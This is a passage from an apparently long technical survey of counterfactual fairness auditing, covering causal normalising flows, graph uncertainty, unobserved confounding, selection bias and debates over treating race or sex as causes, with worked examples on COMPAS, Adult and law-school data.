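When Javaloy and colleagues put variables of unknown order into a block with an arbitrary internal order, they also have to add arrows between blocks. Suppose x₂ and x₃ form a block, and only x₂ directly affects x₄. If x₃ causes x₂ but the flow puts x₂ first, an arrow from x₂ alone can't carry the influence of x₃'s noise to x₄. The method therefore connects every variable in the block to x₄ and relies on training to remove unneeded connections. *Learning Structural Causal Models from Ordering* (2024) also needs only a causal order, and restricts each variable's inputs to its direct causes when the graph is available.

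Learning the missing arrows from data can make counterfactuals less accurate. Han and colleagues tested causal normalising flows on seven synthetic datasets without supplying the true graph. They ran PC, a standard causal-discovery algorithm, on 2,000 records from each dataset and treated the parts of the graph it left unresolved as blocks. On five of the seven, the flow's counterfactual error was larger than the error from assuming that the intervention changed nothing. On the "large backdoor" dataset, the flow's error was 1.57, compared with 0.74 for assuming no change. Javaloy and colleagues had reported an error of 0.01 on a model of that name when the flow had the true graph, though the two experiments differ in other ways. Unlimited data would have determined all seven graphs, so the failures came from learning with a finite sample.

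### An audit over many graphs

Valério and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, replace the single graph with a large collection. With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs without loops, so they let an algorithm propose candidates:

1. Draw bootstrap samples by picking records at random from the training data, with replacement.
2. Run a discovery algorithm on each sample, subject to any arrows the auditor has forbidden. It returns a class of Markov-equivalent graphs.
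3. List every graph in each class and fit a structural causal model to it.
4. Generate counterparts from each model, query the classifier, and compute the switch rates.
5. Report the average switch rates and the range that contains 95% of them.

They also measure how much the graphs disagree. If an arrow e appears in a share pₑ of the graphs, its entropy is

$$H_e = -p_e \log_2 p_e - (1 - p_e)\log_2(1 - p_e)$$

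which is 0 for an arrow that appears in every graph and 1 for an arrow that appears in half of them. The overall figure is the average over all arrows that appear at least once.

Their synthetic test has a binary attribute A, two features X₁ and X₂, and classifiers that use only those features. They drew 100 bootstrap samples under five sets of assumptions. The table gives the positive switch rate for a logistic regression when A changes from 0 to 1.

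| What the auditor assumes | Graphs | Entropy | Positive switch rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 327 | 0.77 | 21% (0–60%) |
| A comes first | 109 | 0.37 | 58% (50–67%) |
| The full causal order | 100 | 0.15 | 58% (50–63%) |
| A does not cause X₁ | 209 | 0.54 | 0.4% (0–7%) |
| A does not cause X₂ | 100 | 0.83 | 18% (0–59%) |

The 21% in the first row is an average that is easy to misread. The counts imply that 91 of the samples gave a chain, A – X₁ – X₂, which has three equivalent graphs, and nine gave a triangle, which has six. Only one of the chain's three graphs makes A a cause of anything, so the average combines graphs with a switch rate near 58% and a larger number in which no decision changes. Counting graphs also gives every direction equal weight, which is odd for an attribute fixed at birth. The range of 0 to 60% better describes what the auditor knows in this case.

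The fourth row has a narrow range around the wrong answer. A does affect X₁ in the process that generated these data, but the auditor has forbidden the arrow, so almost nobody's features change. The false assumption also lowers the entropy from 0.77 to 0.54. Valério and colleagues suggest that a fall in entropy would mean the data support a new restriction, but their own experiment contradicts this. Forbidding arrows can make the remaining graphs agree whether or not the restriction is correct.

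### COMPAS and Adult

Three classifiers trained on the COMPAS data predict reoffending within two years from age, sex, criminal record and current charge, without using race. Causal discovery with no restrictions produced 1,061 graphs. Requiring race, age and sex to come before the other features, with no arrows among the three, reduced this to 352. The table shows the results with these restrictions. A positive decision is a prediction that the defendant will reoffend.

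| Classifier | White defendants who switch to "will reoffend" if Black | Black defendants who switch to "won't reoffend" if White |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7–42.3%) | 37.2% (36.7–37.3%) |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 28.8% (28.8–28.8%) | 28.2% (28.2–28.2%) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5–29.1%) | 39.1% (37.4–41.7%) |

Each rate is a share of the defendants who originally received the opposite prediction. The ranges are surprisingly narrow for an audit over 352 graphs, especially since the entropy of the arrows among race and its descendants rose from 0.26 to 0.33 under the restrictions.

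The audit is robust to disputes about mediators partly because its equations are linear. If race has no causes and every equation is linear, changing race moves each feature by a fixed amount. Any graph that reproduces the average differences between the groups must give nearly the same amounts, whatever the arrows among the other features. But linear equations can also generate impossible records, such as a charge between a misdemeanour and a felony. The narrow ranges reflect disagreement about the arrows, but not about the linear form, the pairing of people with counterparts, or hidden causes.

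The Adult dataset contains 48,842 census records, and the classifiers predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Other researchers have found its graph hard to learn. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) applies three discovery algorithms to it and reports that such methods often leave arrows undirected. Valério and colleagues, who used only ten bootstrap samples, found no clear evidence of discrimination by sex when they did not restrict the order of features in the graph. The share of men who would lose a favourable prediction as women also varied widely across graphs. When they placed age, native country, race and sex before the other features, that share rose and its range narrowed, and they concluded with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women.

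Entropy rose this time, from 0.50 to 0.67. Valério and colleagues attribute the rise to removing arrows that the algorithm had been confident about but that made no sense. Their results list 29 distinct equivalence classes for the restricted setting, which must be a mistake because ten samples can't produce that many. Still, the finding against the classifiers depends mainly on the assumption that sex comes before occupation and working hours, which few people would dispute.

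A learned class of graphs can also guide the choice of features for a fair predictor. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) keeps only features that are non-descendants of A in every graph in the class. On synthetic data with ten variables and a learned class, this predictor had an average unfairness of 0.079, compared with 0.264 for one that used all features and 0.203 for one that left out only A. Its unfairness would have been zero if the algorithm had learned the class correctly.

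### Fairness under several models at once

When experts disagree about the graph, requiring a classifier to be fair under every candidate is too strict, as Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) show in *When Worlds Collide*. In the college example, let f(x, a) be the decision rule. Fairness under X = A + U requires f(x, 0) = f(x + 1, 1). Fairness under the reversed graph requires f(x, 0) = f(x, 1), because changing A leaves the score unchanged. Together these give f(x, 0) = f(x + 1, 0), so applicants whose scores differ by one point must get the same decision. If the rule also never favours a lower score over a higher one, it must accept everyone or reject everyone.

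Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small difference. Under each candidate model, a person's prediction and their counterpart's may differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. They train the classifier to minimise

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_{j} \text{average of } \max\big(0,\ |f(x, a) - f(x'_j, a')| - \varepsilon\big)$$

where x′ⱼ is the counterpart under model j. They then choose the smallest λ for which the condition holds for 95% of people in every model.

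The experiments used the law-school data, with the two models from 2017 as candidates, and COMPAS, with two models that differ over whether a defendant's charge and record affect the COMPAS score. As ε shrank, the law-school predictor lost accuracy. On COMPAS, with a small δ, both a three-layer neural network and a logistic regression predicted reoffending clearly better than a constant rule. The experiments used the same candidates to train and check the classifiers, so they can't show what happens if every candidate is wrong.

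Russell and colleagues reject the simpler option of averaging the fair predictions from the different models, because the average can be unfair to a person under every model. They add that a regulator may want a limit on the worst case. For the same reasons, an auditor can report the flip rate under each graph separately. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that the method still needs a finite list of fully specified models and gives no way to obtain one. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) also starts from a set of models and combines them into a single fair prediction.

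### Models that are given no graph

*FairPFN* appears to remove the need for a causal graph. It is a transformer that its developers pretrained on about 1.5 million synthetic causal systems. For each system, they generated a biased dataset and a second set of outcomes with all the arrows out of the protected attribute A removed, then trained the transformer to predict those outcomes from the biased dataset. A user supplies a real dataset, marks the protected attribute, and gets predictions without further training.

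The causal assumptions are now built into the synthetic systems used to train the transformer. In all of them, the protected attribute A is binary and has no causes, so the direction of the arrow in the college example is fixed before the transformer receives any applicant data. When the developers tested it on data in which other variables did cause A, it behaved like an ordinary classifier and removed none of A's effect. The same happened when there were several protected attributes at once. On the law-school data, it reduced the influence of race on its predictions but made them more strongly correlated with sex.

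Changing race altered FairPFN's average prediction by less than 0.01 on the law-school and Adult data. The largest individual change was below 0.05 for the law students. For Adult, the main text gives a maximum below 0.2, but an appendix gives 0.75. To measure these changes, the developers had to generate counterparts from an assumed graph, so the evaluation still needs a causal graph, although the predictor doesn't. FairPFN also makes its own predictions and can't audit somebody else's classifier.

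Han and colleagues' system, CAFE, is closer to what an auditor needs, although they did not design it for fairness. The user gives it a dataset, one person's full record and a hypothetical change, and it returns a probability distribution for one of that person's variables. In the example with six equivalent models, the right answer is a 1/2 chance that Y stays the same, a 1/3 chance that it changes by half as much as T, and a 1/6 chance that it changes by a third as much as T. A single flow would have returned one of these three outcomes as certain. CAFE's error in the mean of the distribution fell from 0.46 with 50 records to 0.09 with 1,000.

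Those weights come from the training systems, in which all six orders are equally likely, noise is additive and there are no hidden variables. Additive noise alone excludes the college's reversed graph, since a binary A can't equal a function of the score plus independent noise. Auditors face another obstacle because CAFE predicts one variable at a time, while a classifier needs all of a counterpart's features together.

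### Routes that count as fair

Under counterfactual fairness, every route by which the protected attribute A influences a decision is unfair, but *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) treats only some routes as unfair. Under its definition, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had A been different along the unfair routes alone. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes how to compute the counterpart. We work through the variables in causal order, passing on the new value a′ along the unfair routes and the person's actual value a along the others. If every route is unfair, the result is the ordinary counterpart.

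Suppose that preparation, M, accounts for part of the difference in scores at the college:

$$M = A + V, \qquad X = 0.4A + 0.6M + U$$

The total effect of A is still 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and we can choose the variances of U and V so that each group's scores have the same distribution as before. An auditor who accepts the route through preparation changes A only in the term 0.4A. The applicant with A = 0 and a score of 0.5 now has a counterpart who scores 0.9 instead of 1.5, and the college rejects both applicant and counterpart. The flip rate falls from 34% to 12% in group A = 0 and to 16% in group A = 1.

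Chiappa and Gillam's main example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where 45.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants were admitted. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and Chiappa and Gillam consider it fair for sex to affect admission through choice of department. They added artificial discrimination against women to the data, then removed it with their method. The resulting predictions were 67.1% accurate, compared with 67.9% for predictions from department alone and 71.6% for predictions from department and sex.

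In the Adult data, the direct effect of sex on income counts as unfair, as does every route through marital status. Routes through education or work that bypass marital status count as fair. The method infers a person's noise, corrects their marital status, and recomputes education and work from the corrected value while keeping sex's direct influence on them. At first the inferred noise for marital status differed sharply between men and women, so it still carried information about sex. A training penalty removed most of the difference. The fair classifier then had an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 83% for the unfair one.

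Disputed arrows among mediators matter more in a path-specific audit than in an ordinary one. Chiappa and Gillam's graph has an arrow from marital status to education, so the part of sex's effect on education that passes through marital status counts as unfair. But the arrow could run the other way, since some people marry only after finishing their studies, and then none of the effect on education would pass through marital status. With linear equations, the ordinary counterfactual would be much the same under either graph, but the path-specific one could be quite different.

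An auditor who only wants to separate the direct effect from all the indirect ones can avoid this dispute. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), a survey by Plečko and Bareinboim, sorts variables into the protected attribute, mediators, confounders and the outcome, and doesn't require knowing the arrows within each group. Even with a correct graph, a path-specific counterpart can't be observed, because it combines a score from one world with preparation from another, and no experiment could put a person in both. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) accepts that such cross-world assumptions are untestable, but argues that any substantial claim about fairness to an individual needs them.

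Auditors can agree on which causal routes exist, which is a factual question, and still disagree about which are acceptable, which is a moral and sometimes a legal one. In the German Credit audits, Javaloy and colleagues used Chiappa's graph but counted every effect of sex as unfair. Chiappa and Gillam objected to the direct effect and to the routes through checking account, savings and housing, but accepted the route through the size and length of the loan. The two audits could therefore reach different verdicts on the same classifier with the same graph. Someone who believed that schools steer girls away from the subjects with high admission rates would also reach a different verdict on Berkeley. In American law, a company can defend some indirect effects as a business necessity, and European law has a similar test of objective justification.

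Russell and colleagues suggest representing a strict meritocrat's view, that hours of study should count in full, as another candidate model with some arrows omitted. A reader of the audit then can't tell whether a missing arrow means that race has no effect on study or that the effect is acceptable. Data can refute the first claim but not the second, so an auditor should draw every arrow believed to exist and list the acceptable paths separately.

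## Hidden common causes and selected samples

An auditor can draw every arrow among the recorded variables correctly and still get the wrong counterparts if an unrecorded variable, called an unobserved confounder, affects both the protected attribute A and the features X. Javaloy and colleagues assume that there are no unobserved confounders. This assumption matters a great deal in an audit because the flow then models every association between A and X as an effect of A.

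### A gap that group membership did not cause

Suppose that group membership has no effect on test scores at the college. Scores depend instead on the region where an applicant grew up, which the college does not record. Let R be the quality of the region's schools, measured in points on the test. Regions with better schools also have more members of group A = 1:

$$P(A = 1 \mid R = r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2r - 1)}}, \qquad X = R + \varepsilon$$

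The equation for X does not contain A. Suppose ε is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.5. Within each group, R is also normal with variance 0.5, and its mean is 0 in group A = 0 and 1 in group A = 1. Scores then have variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 in group A = 0 and mean 1 in group A = 1, as they do under X = A + U.

A flow fitted to these records has one noise value for A and one for X, and it assumes the two are independent. The noise behind the scores must therefore have the same distribution in both groups, so the one-point gap can only come from the function that turns noise into scores. Training gives T(x; a) = x − a, as before. The applicant with A = 0 and a score of 0.5 gets a counterpart with a score of 1.5, and the estimated flip rate is 34% in each group. But changing this applicant's group would not change their region or score, and the true flip rate is zero.

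The usual checks find nothing wrong. The flow fits held-out records perfectly, and the noise it recovers, x − a, is independent of A.

Region could also explain only part of the gap, or partly hide a larger effect of A. The table shows the true flip rates for four combinations that all produce the same data. A negative figure for region means group A = 1 is more common where schools are worse.

| Effect of A on the score | Gap due to region | True flip rate, A = 0 | True flip rate, A = 1 | Flow's flip rate |
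|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 68% | 48% | 34% |
| 1 | 0 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% | 19% | 34% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 34% |

Signed averages for each group are also wrong here, even though they do not depend on how people pair with counterparts. Inferring unfairness from unequal acceptance rates is also a mistake. If region explains the whole gap, the college's classifier is counterfactually fair even though it accepts 16% of one group and 50% of the other. Researchers can measure such errors on synthetic data, and the benchmark generator by Panayiotou and colleagues lets them hide a chosen share of the variables from the method they are testing.

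### Can race or sex have a hidden common cause?

Kusner and colleagues expected demographic attributes to be unconfounded. This is nearly true for sex at birth, because chance decides it almost regardless of the parents' income or address. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) accept it as an approximation for a country's whole population, which they loosely compare to a large randomised trial.

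They do not accept it for race. A child's ancestry determines how others will classify the child by race, and it also affects the family's wealth, the parents' schooling and the neighbourhood the child is born into. These affect almost anything an auditor might find in a file. Place of birth can likewise affect both a person's nationality or religion and the contents of their file.

Kusner and colleagues would usually treat the causes of a protected attribute, such as the mother's race, as protected too. The action step then changes both the mother's race and the person's, so effects of the mother's race, such as family income, count as effects of the protected attributes. Fawkes and colleagues reply that the mother's race is correlated with the wealth and neighbourhood of the generation before her, so the same problem arises one generation earlier.

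Protecting more variables also changes what the audit measures. Suppose the college protected region as well as group, and defined an applicant's counterpart as a member of the other group from a region whose schools were correspondingly better or worse. With a one-point difference in R, the counterpart of the applicant who scored 0.5 would score 1.5, and the flip rate would be 34%. The flow's figure would then be correct as the effect of changing group and region together, but the records can't support an auditor's claim that it is the effect of group alone.

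*Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) instead uses auxiliary variables to try to infer the properties that give rise to the attribute.

### Who gets into the file

Even sex at birth can become associated with the noise if the data leave some people out. A college has records only of people who applied. A bank observes repayment only for the applicants it approved, and if it held women to a stricter standard, the women in its dataset will be safer borrowers than the men. If police stop members of one group on weaker suspicion, the people they stop from that group will be less likely to have done anything wrong.

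In a hypothetical population of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each sex have high drive, which nobody records. Everyone with high drive passes an entrance test, and everyone else fails it. Among people with high drive, 60% of each sex apply. Among the rest, 40% of the men apply but only 10% of the women, because others discourage the women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with high drive | 300 | 300 |
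| Other applicants | 200 | 50 |
| Share who pass | 60% | 86% |

A flow fitted to the applicants treats the gap of 26 percentage points as an effect of sex. Its estimate of the share of men who failed but would have passed as women is 26%, when the true share is zero.

Selection can also hide discrimination. Suppose the test is biased and fails 30% of the 300 women with high drive, all of whom would have passed if they were men. Then 210 of the 350 women pass, which is 60%, the same rate as for the men. The flow estimates no effect of sex, although 90 women failed because they were women.

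Unequal application rates do no harm by themselves. If women had applied at half the men's rate whatever their drive, the share of applicants with high drive would have been the same for both sexes. Fawkes and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take a person from group a with features x. Let q be their chance of being in the file, q′ the chance they would have had in group a′, and Q and Q′ the overall chances for the two groups. Assuming that the noise is independent in the whole population and that A has no causes there, a model with the same two properties can give the right counterfactuals for the people in the file only if

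$$\frac{q}{Q} = \frac{q'}{Q'}$$

for all values of x, a and a′. In words, changing someone's group may change their chance of being in the file only in proportion to the groups' overall chances. A man without high drive breaks this condition, since his chance of applying is 0.8 times the men's average but would be 0.29 times the women's average if he were a woman.

### A test for selection

The condition can be tested without a causal model of the features. If it holds, the chance that any kind of woman is in the file is at most the women's overall chance divided by the men's, because no probability can exceed 1. Fawkes and colleagues estimated this limit for three popular datasets from the share of women in each and in the general population. Their estimates are 0.475 for the Adult census data, 0.753 for the law-school data and 0.421 for German Credit.

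Adult fails the test because its compilers kept everyone in the census extract who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman who met the rules was therefore included with probability 1, well above 0.475. This means no model with independent noise and an uncaused sex variable can produce the right counterfactuals for Adult, whatever its arrows. The audit of Adult over many causal graphs, which concluded with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women, varied the arrows but always assumed independent noise and an uncaused sex variable. Chiappa's path-specific results on Adult aren't guaranteed to be correct for the same reason. Both conclusions may still be true, but the data can't establish them in the way those studies proposed.

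For the other two datasets, an auditor would have to find a kind of woman whose chance of being in the file exceeds the ceiling. Fawkes and colleagues warn that failing to find one proves little. In the example above, the ceiling is 350/500, or 70%, and no woman has more than a 60% chance of applying, so the file passes the test even though selection created the entire gap.

### What the counterpart of an applicant would mean

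The standard model implies that if all the male applicants to law school had been born female, they would as a group look just like the women who did apply. In the model, they would all still have gone to college, taken the LSAT and applied. Fawkes and colleagues ask readers to imagine this in the 1950s, when many of these men would not have reached college if they had been born female.

They consider two ways to keep using the counterpart. One restricts the audit to people who would have been in the file whatever their sex, but nobody can tell who those people are. The other imagines that a person's sex changes at the moment they apply. Their grades and LSAT score already exist by then and should stay the same, so the audit changes only the sex entry in their record.

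Their other example is a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who applies to law school despite it is probably exceptional, and would have been an outstanding candidate without it. A model fitted to applicants instead gives their counterfactual the features of an average applicant without the disability.

Silva calls the paper excellent and agrees that selection matters, adding that selection often differs between the training data and the people a model is later used on. But Silva disputes the disability example. Suppose two applicants have the same score, only one has the disability, and the disability never raises anyone's score. The disabled applicant would have scored at least as well without it, and the other applicant would have scored no better with it. A fair predictor that rises with a person's scores both with and without the disability therefore can't rank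 the disabled applicant lower.

In the college example, suppose that A = 0 means having a disability that lowers a person's score by one point, and that only people who score above 1 apply. The median applicant with the disability scores 1.41 and would have scored 2.41 without it. The median applicant without the disability scores 1.67, so the flow gives the disabled applicant a counterpart with 1.67. The flow's correction preserves Silva's ordering but makes up for only a quarter of the true disadvantage. Silva's argument holds if the counterparts are correct but, as Fawkes and colleagues object, a model fitted to applicants doesn't provide correct ones.

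### Putting a limit on the hidden cause

An auditor who can't rule out a hidden cause can assume a limit on its strength and report every result consistent with that limit. This is called sensitivity analysis, and it dates back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. If experts agree that region explains between none and half of the gap at the college, the flip rate for group A = 0 lies between 15% and 34%.

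Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied the idea to predictors built from noise. Their procedure compares two models with the same arrows:

1. Fit model A, which assumes independent noise, and train a fair predictor on the noise it recovers.
2. Fit model B, which allows the noise terms of different features to be correlated, up to a limit p.
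3. Compute everyone's counterpart under model B, and put it through the predictor from model A.
4. Find the correlations within the limit that make the average squared change in prediction as large as possible.

An auditor can also find the smallest correlation p that would make the unfairness unacceptable, then ask experts whether a correlation of that size is plausible.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested the method on the law-school data, with race as the protected attribute, and on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where the predictor estimated health from three measures of satisfaction at work. In both cases unfairness rose quickly for small correlations, then levelled off and rose again near the end of the range. For the law-school data, the plateau ran from a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.9. They suspect that a slight misfit of the model caused the first rise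 and numerical instability caused the last, so the curve may be a poor guide to the effect of confounding at either end.

They also report that the fair predictor was less unfair than two ordinary regressions at every level of confounding. However, this compares different quantities, because they scored the regressions by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, rather than by how much those predictions changed between a person and their counterpart.

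The method's main limitation for an audit is that its hidden causes link features only to one another, so it would not help the college, where the hidden cause links the score to A.

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow hidden causes of the protected attribute. They limit the strength of these causes with a number, Γ, instead of assuming there are none. For a binary attribute, this means that among people with the same recorded background, no value of the hidden cause is more than Γ times as common in one group as in the other. Setting Γ = 1 rules out such causes.

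An auditor can use this scale to work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result. The college accepts 50% of group A = 1 and 15.9% of group A = 0. If group had no effect on scores, whatever gets applicants accepted would have to be about 3.2 times as common in group A = 1 (0.50/0.159). An auditor who is confident that no hidden cause is so unevenly distributed can conclude that group membership has some effect. But the limit Γ must hold for every value of the hidden cause, and extreme values are often the most unevenly distributed. In the region example, the ratio is 20 at R = 2 and grows without bound, so no finite Γ is large enough.

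Schröder and colleagues derive lower and upper bounds, for a given Γ, on three quantities: the direct effect of A, its indirect effect through mediators, and the non-causal association through confounders. The table shows these bounds for three neural networks on synthetic data with a hidden cause, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Non-causal association |
|---|---|---|---|
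| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Trained to be fair, ignoring hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Trained to be fair, allowing for hidden causes | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

For the first network, the bounds on the direct and indirect effects are 0.08 and 0.11 wide, narrow enough to exclude zero. The auditor can call this network unfair without knowing what the hidden cause is, provided Γ is large enough. The second network looks better but still has a direct effect of about 0.05, though that figure varied by about 0.05 between runs.

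They also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a survey of American inmates. The unconstrained network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the network that allowed for hidden causes predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the result shows how the method behaves but not whether its bounds are right. The bounds are all on average effects, so an auditor who wants a flip rate would still have to decide how to pair each person with a counterpart.

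### Flows with correlated noise

The correlation between the flow's noise terms cannot be learned from the college's data alone, because the four rows of the first table fit the records equally well with different amounts of dependence between A and the noise. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) lists the usual sources of the extra information needed: randomised trials, instrumental variables, proxies for the hidden cause, and the pattern among many causes that share it.

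*Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (2024) assumes that the hidden cause has a few distinct values and that each produces its own cluster in the data. Its flow therefore starts from a mixture of several normal distributions instead of one. Scores at the college form a single normal curve in each group, so there are no clusters to find.

*Flow IV* uses an instrumental variable, a source of variation in the cause that is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. One of its tests uses images of handwritten digits in which higher digits tend to be brighter, so the digit is a hidden common cause of brightness and image. When the researchers raised the brightness of a 4, a flow without the instrument turned it into higher digits, while Flow IV only brightened it. Flow IV's mean squared error was 0.0020, against 0.0149 for the flow without the instrument.

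Results on real data can be much less precise. An earlier study used Chinese steel production as an instrument for Chinese aid to African regions, and found that aid slightly increased the regions' night-time light, a sign of economic activity. The confidence interval from Flow IV's more flexible model included an effect of zero as well as most of the earlier estimate.

An auditor would struggle to use Flow IV for race or sex. The instrument would have to change a person's race or sex while affecting nothing else in their life, and the theorem behind the method covers continuous causes, not categorical ones. Flow IV could be more useful for later variables in the causal graph, for example to estimate how the size of a loan affects repayment.

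### Proxies for the hidden cause

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about an unrecorded one, as parents' income does about the schools in a region. Adjusting for a single proxy is usually not enough. Suppose the college records W = R + η, where η is independent error with variance 0.5. Among applicants with the same W, the score gap between groups falls from 1 to 0.5, so an auditor would still conclude that group membership matters.

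A second proxy, V, with its own independent error, solves the problem in a linear model. The two proxies have only R in common, so within each group their covariance equals the variance of R, which is 0.5. The covariance of X and W within each group is also 0.5. The ratio of the two covariances is 1, so a one-point rise in R raises the score by one point. The groups differ by one point in W, and therefore in R, which accounts for the whole gap in scores. The estimated effect of A is therefore zero, which is correct. This works only if A does not affect either proxy.

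*DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) adds proxies to a causal normalising flow. The user supplies a causal graph that shows where the hidden causes act. According to Almodóvar's project summary, the method combines the flow with variational inference, the technique autoencoders use to estimate unrecorded variables. A single trained model can be used to answer every causal question that the graph and the proxies allow. DeCaFlow was more accurate than existing methods on Ecoli70, a benchmark with three hidden causes, tens of recorded variables and hundreds of causal questions.

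Almodóvar and colleagues also prove that their model can determine a counterfactual whenever it can determine the matching effect of an intervention. This can't hold for all causal models, because even a randomised experiment doesn't show what score each person would have had in the other group. The result must therefore depend on restrictions like those a flow places on its equations, so using proxies avoids the assumption about hidden causes but still requires the one about ranks.

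DeCaFlow handles only continuous variables, a restriction that *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) identifies as a limit of such methods. DeCaFlow's results therefore do not cover audits that code sex or race as 0 and 1. The name "deconfounding flows" can also mislead, because *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) uses it for a method that corrects only for recorded confounders and assumes there are no hidden ones.

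The user must also know which hidden causes exist. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) infers hidden causes with an autoencoder. It warns that each hidden cause needs at least one recorded proxy, and that a missing proxy can lead to unfair inferences without anyone noticing. A college that recorded two good proxies for school quality but none for inherited wealth would correct for school quality but still attribute the effect of wealth to group membership.

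## What it means to change a person's race or sex

In the action step, an auditor sets a variable to another value. If the variable is the size of a loan, the corresponding change in the world is easy to describe, because the bank could have offered a different sum. If the variable is race or sex, it is much less clear what would have had to happen, and when, to make this person their counterpart. Some critics think the phrase "the same person with a different race" has no definite meaning. If so, an auditor could not say what the counterpart's score of 1.5 represents, even with a correct graph and no hidden causes.

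### No causation without manipulation

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin coined this slogan. Holland's argument has four steps:

1. The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between their outcome with it and their outcome without it.
2. This comparison makes sense only if the same person could have been in either situation.
3. An attribute can change only if the person changes, and then they are no longer the same unit.
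4. An attribute such as race is therefore not a cause, and statements about its "effects" describe associations.

Holland wrote in a 1986 article that an attribute "cannot be a cause in an experiment" (quoted in Kohler-Hausmann, 2019, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*). In *Causation and Race* (2003), Holland still gives race a role, because the effect of a genuine treatment can differ between races. At the college, Holland could ask whether a preparatory course raises scores more in one group than in the other.

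A flow audit follows a path from A to the features, then from the features to the decision. Holland's argument undermines only the first step, because an auditor can test the second by submitting any record to the classifier and seeing what it returns. An auditor who accepted the argument could still publish the 34% flip rate, but only as a comparison between people with the same rank in their respective groups.

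Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, cite the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's reply that researchers can't make people smoke, yet they estimate the effects of smoking by comparing similar people who do and don't. This reply addresses practical obstacles to manipulation, but a smoker could have avoided cigarettes and remained the same person, whereas Holland denies that someone could have been of another race and remained the same person. Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, takes the middle position that when nobody can say how to manipulate a property, it is often a sign that the causal claim is unclear and needs disambiguating.

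### When an attribute includes its supposed effects

Kohler-Hausmann thinks that the debate about manipulation misses the main problem. On the constructivist view of race, which she holds, practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration law created the racial categories. Skin colour marks membership of a category, but the category itself consists of social relations and meanings. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turn this into an objection to causal graphs, which Mossé and colleagues set out as follows:

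- A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes worse treatment.
- Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, meaning that we can change it separately from the model's other variables.
- Race is partly made up of those other variables, so it isn't modular.
- Causal models therefore can't represent racial discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the third premise with religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, much as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule without causing it. A causal graph might instead show them as effects, with an arrow from "Catholic" to each. If every Catholic went to a synagogue on Saturday instead of Mass on Sunday, that graph would still treat "Catholic" as the same variable with the same other effects. They make the same point about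 sex and the choice of a university department. If mathematics were no longer associated with men, being a man or a woman would itself mean something slightly different.

Suppose an auditor's causal graph has the equation N = f(A, U), where N is a person's neighbourhood and A is their race. Abduction is supposed to recover U, the part of the neighbourhood that doesn't depend on race. If a person's neighbourhood is part of what makes them a member of their race, the auditor has no such part to hold fixed when changing A.

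A normalising flow will produce a counterfactual even when the arrow it was fitted with is not causal. Suppose a dataset records the colour and wavelength of lamps, with red lamps spread evenly between 620 and 750 nanometres and blue ones between 450 and 495. If the flow is fitted with an arrow from colour to wavelength, the blue counterfactual of a red lamp at 659 nanometres has a wavelength of 463.5, because both values are 30% of the way up their ranges. The fit is perfect and the noise is independent of colour. But a short wavelength is what makes a lamp blue, so the flow has only matched lamps by rank and has not identified an effect of colour.

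The strength of this objection depends on the audit. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine one Catholic who never goes to Mass, but they argue that such a case doesn't separate being Catholic from going to Mass at the level of society. An ordinary counterfactual audit also changes one person at a time in an unchanged society, and it changes neighbourhood and schooling along with race. A path-specific audit is more exposed to the objection because it changes race but holds some of these features at their actual values. Interpreting the noise remains a problem in both.

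Their other argument is about what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who was bullied by someone with attached earlobes might reject every applicant who has them. An audit with earlobes as the protected attribute would find a high flip rate. We would call the officer irrational or unkind, but we would hardly call this the kind of discrimination the law exists to prevent, because earlobes have no bearing on anyone's standing in society. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that detecting discrimination requires an account of what the category is and a moral theory of fair treatment given that category. Defenders of counterfactual fairness can accept much of this, since they already treat the choice of protected attributes as a value judgement. But it means a flip rate alone can't establish that a decision was wrongful.

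### Race as a summary of other facts

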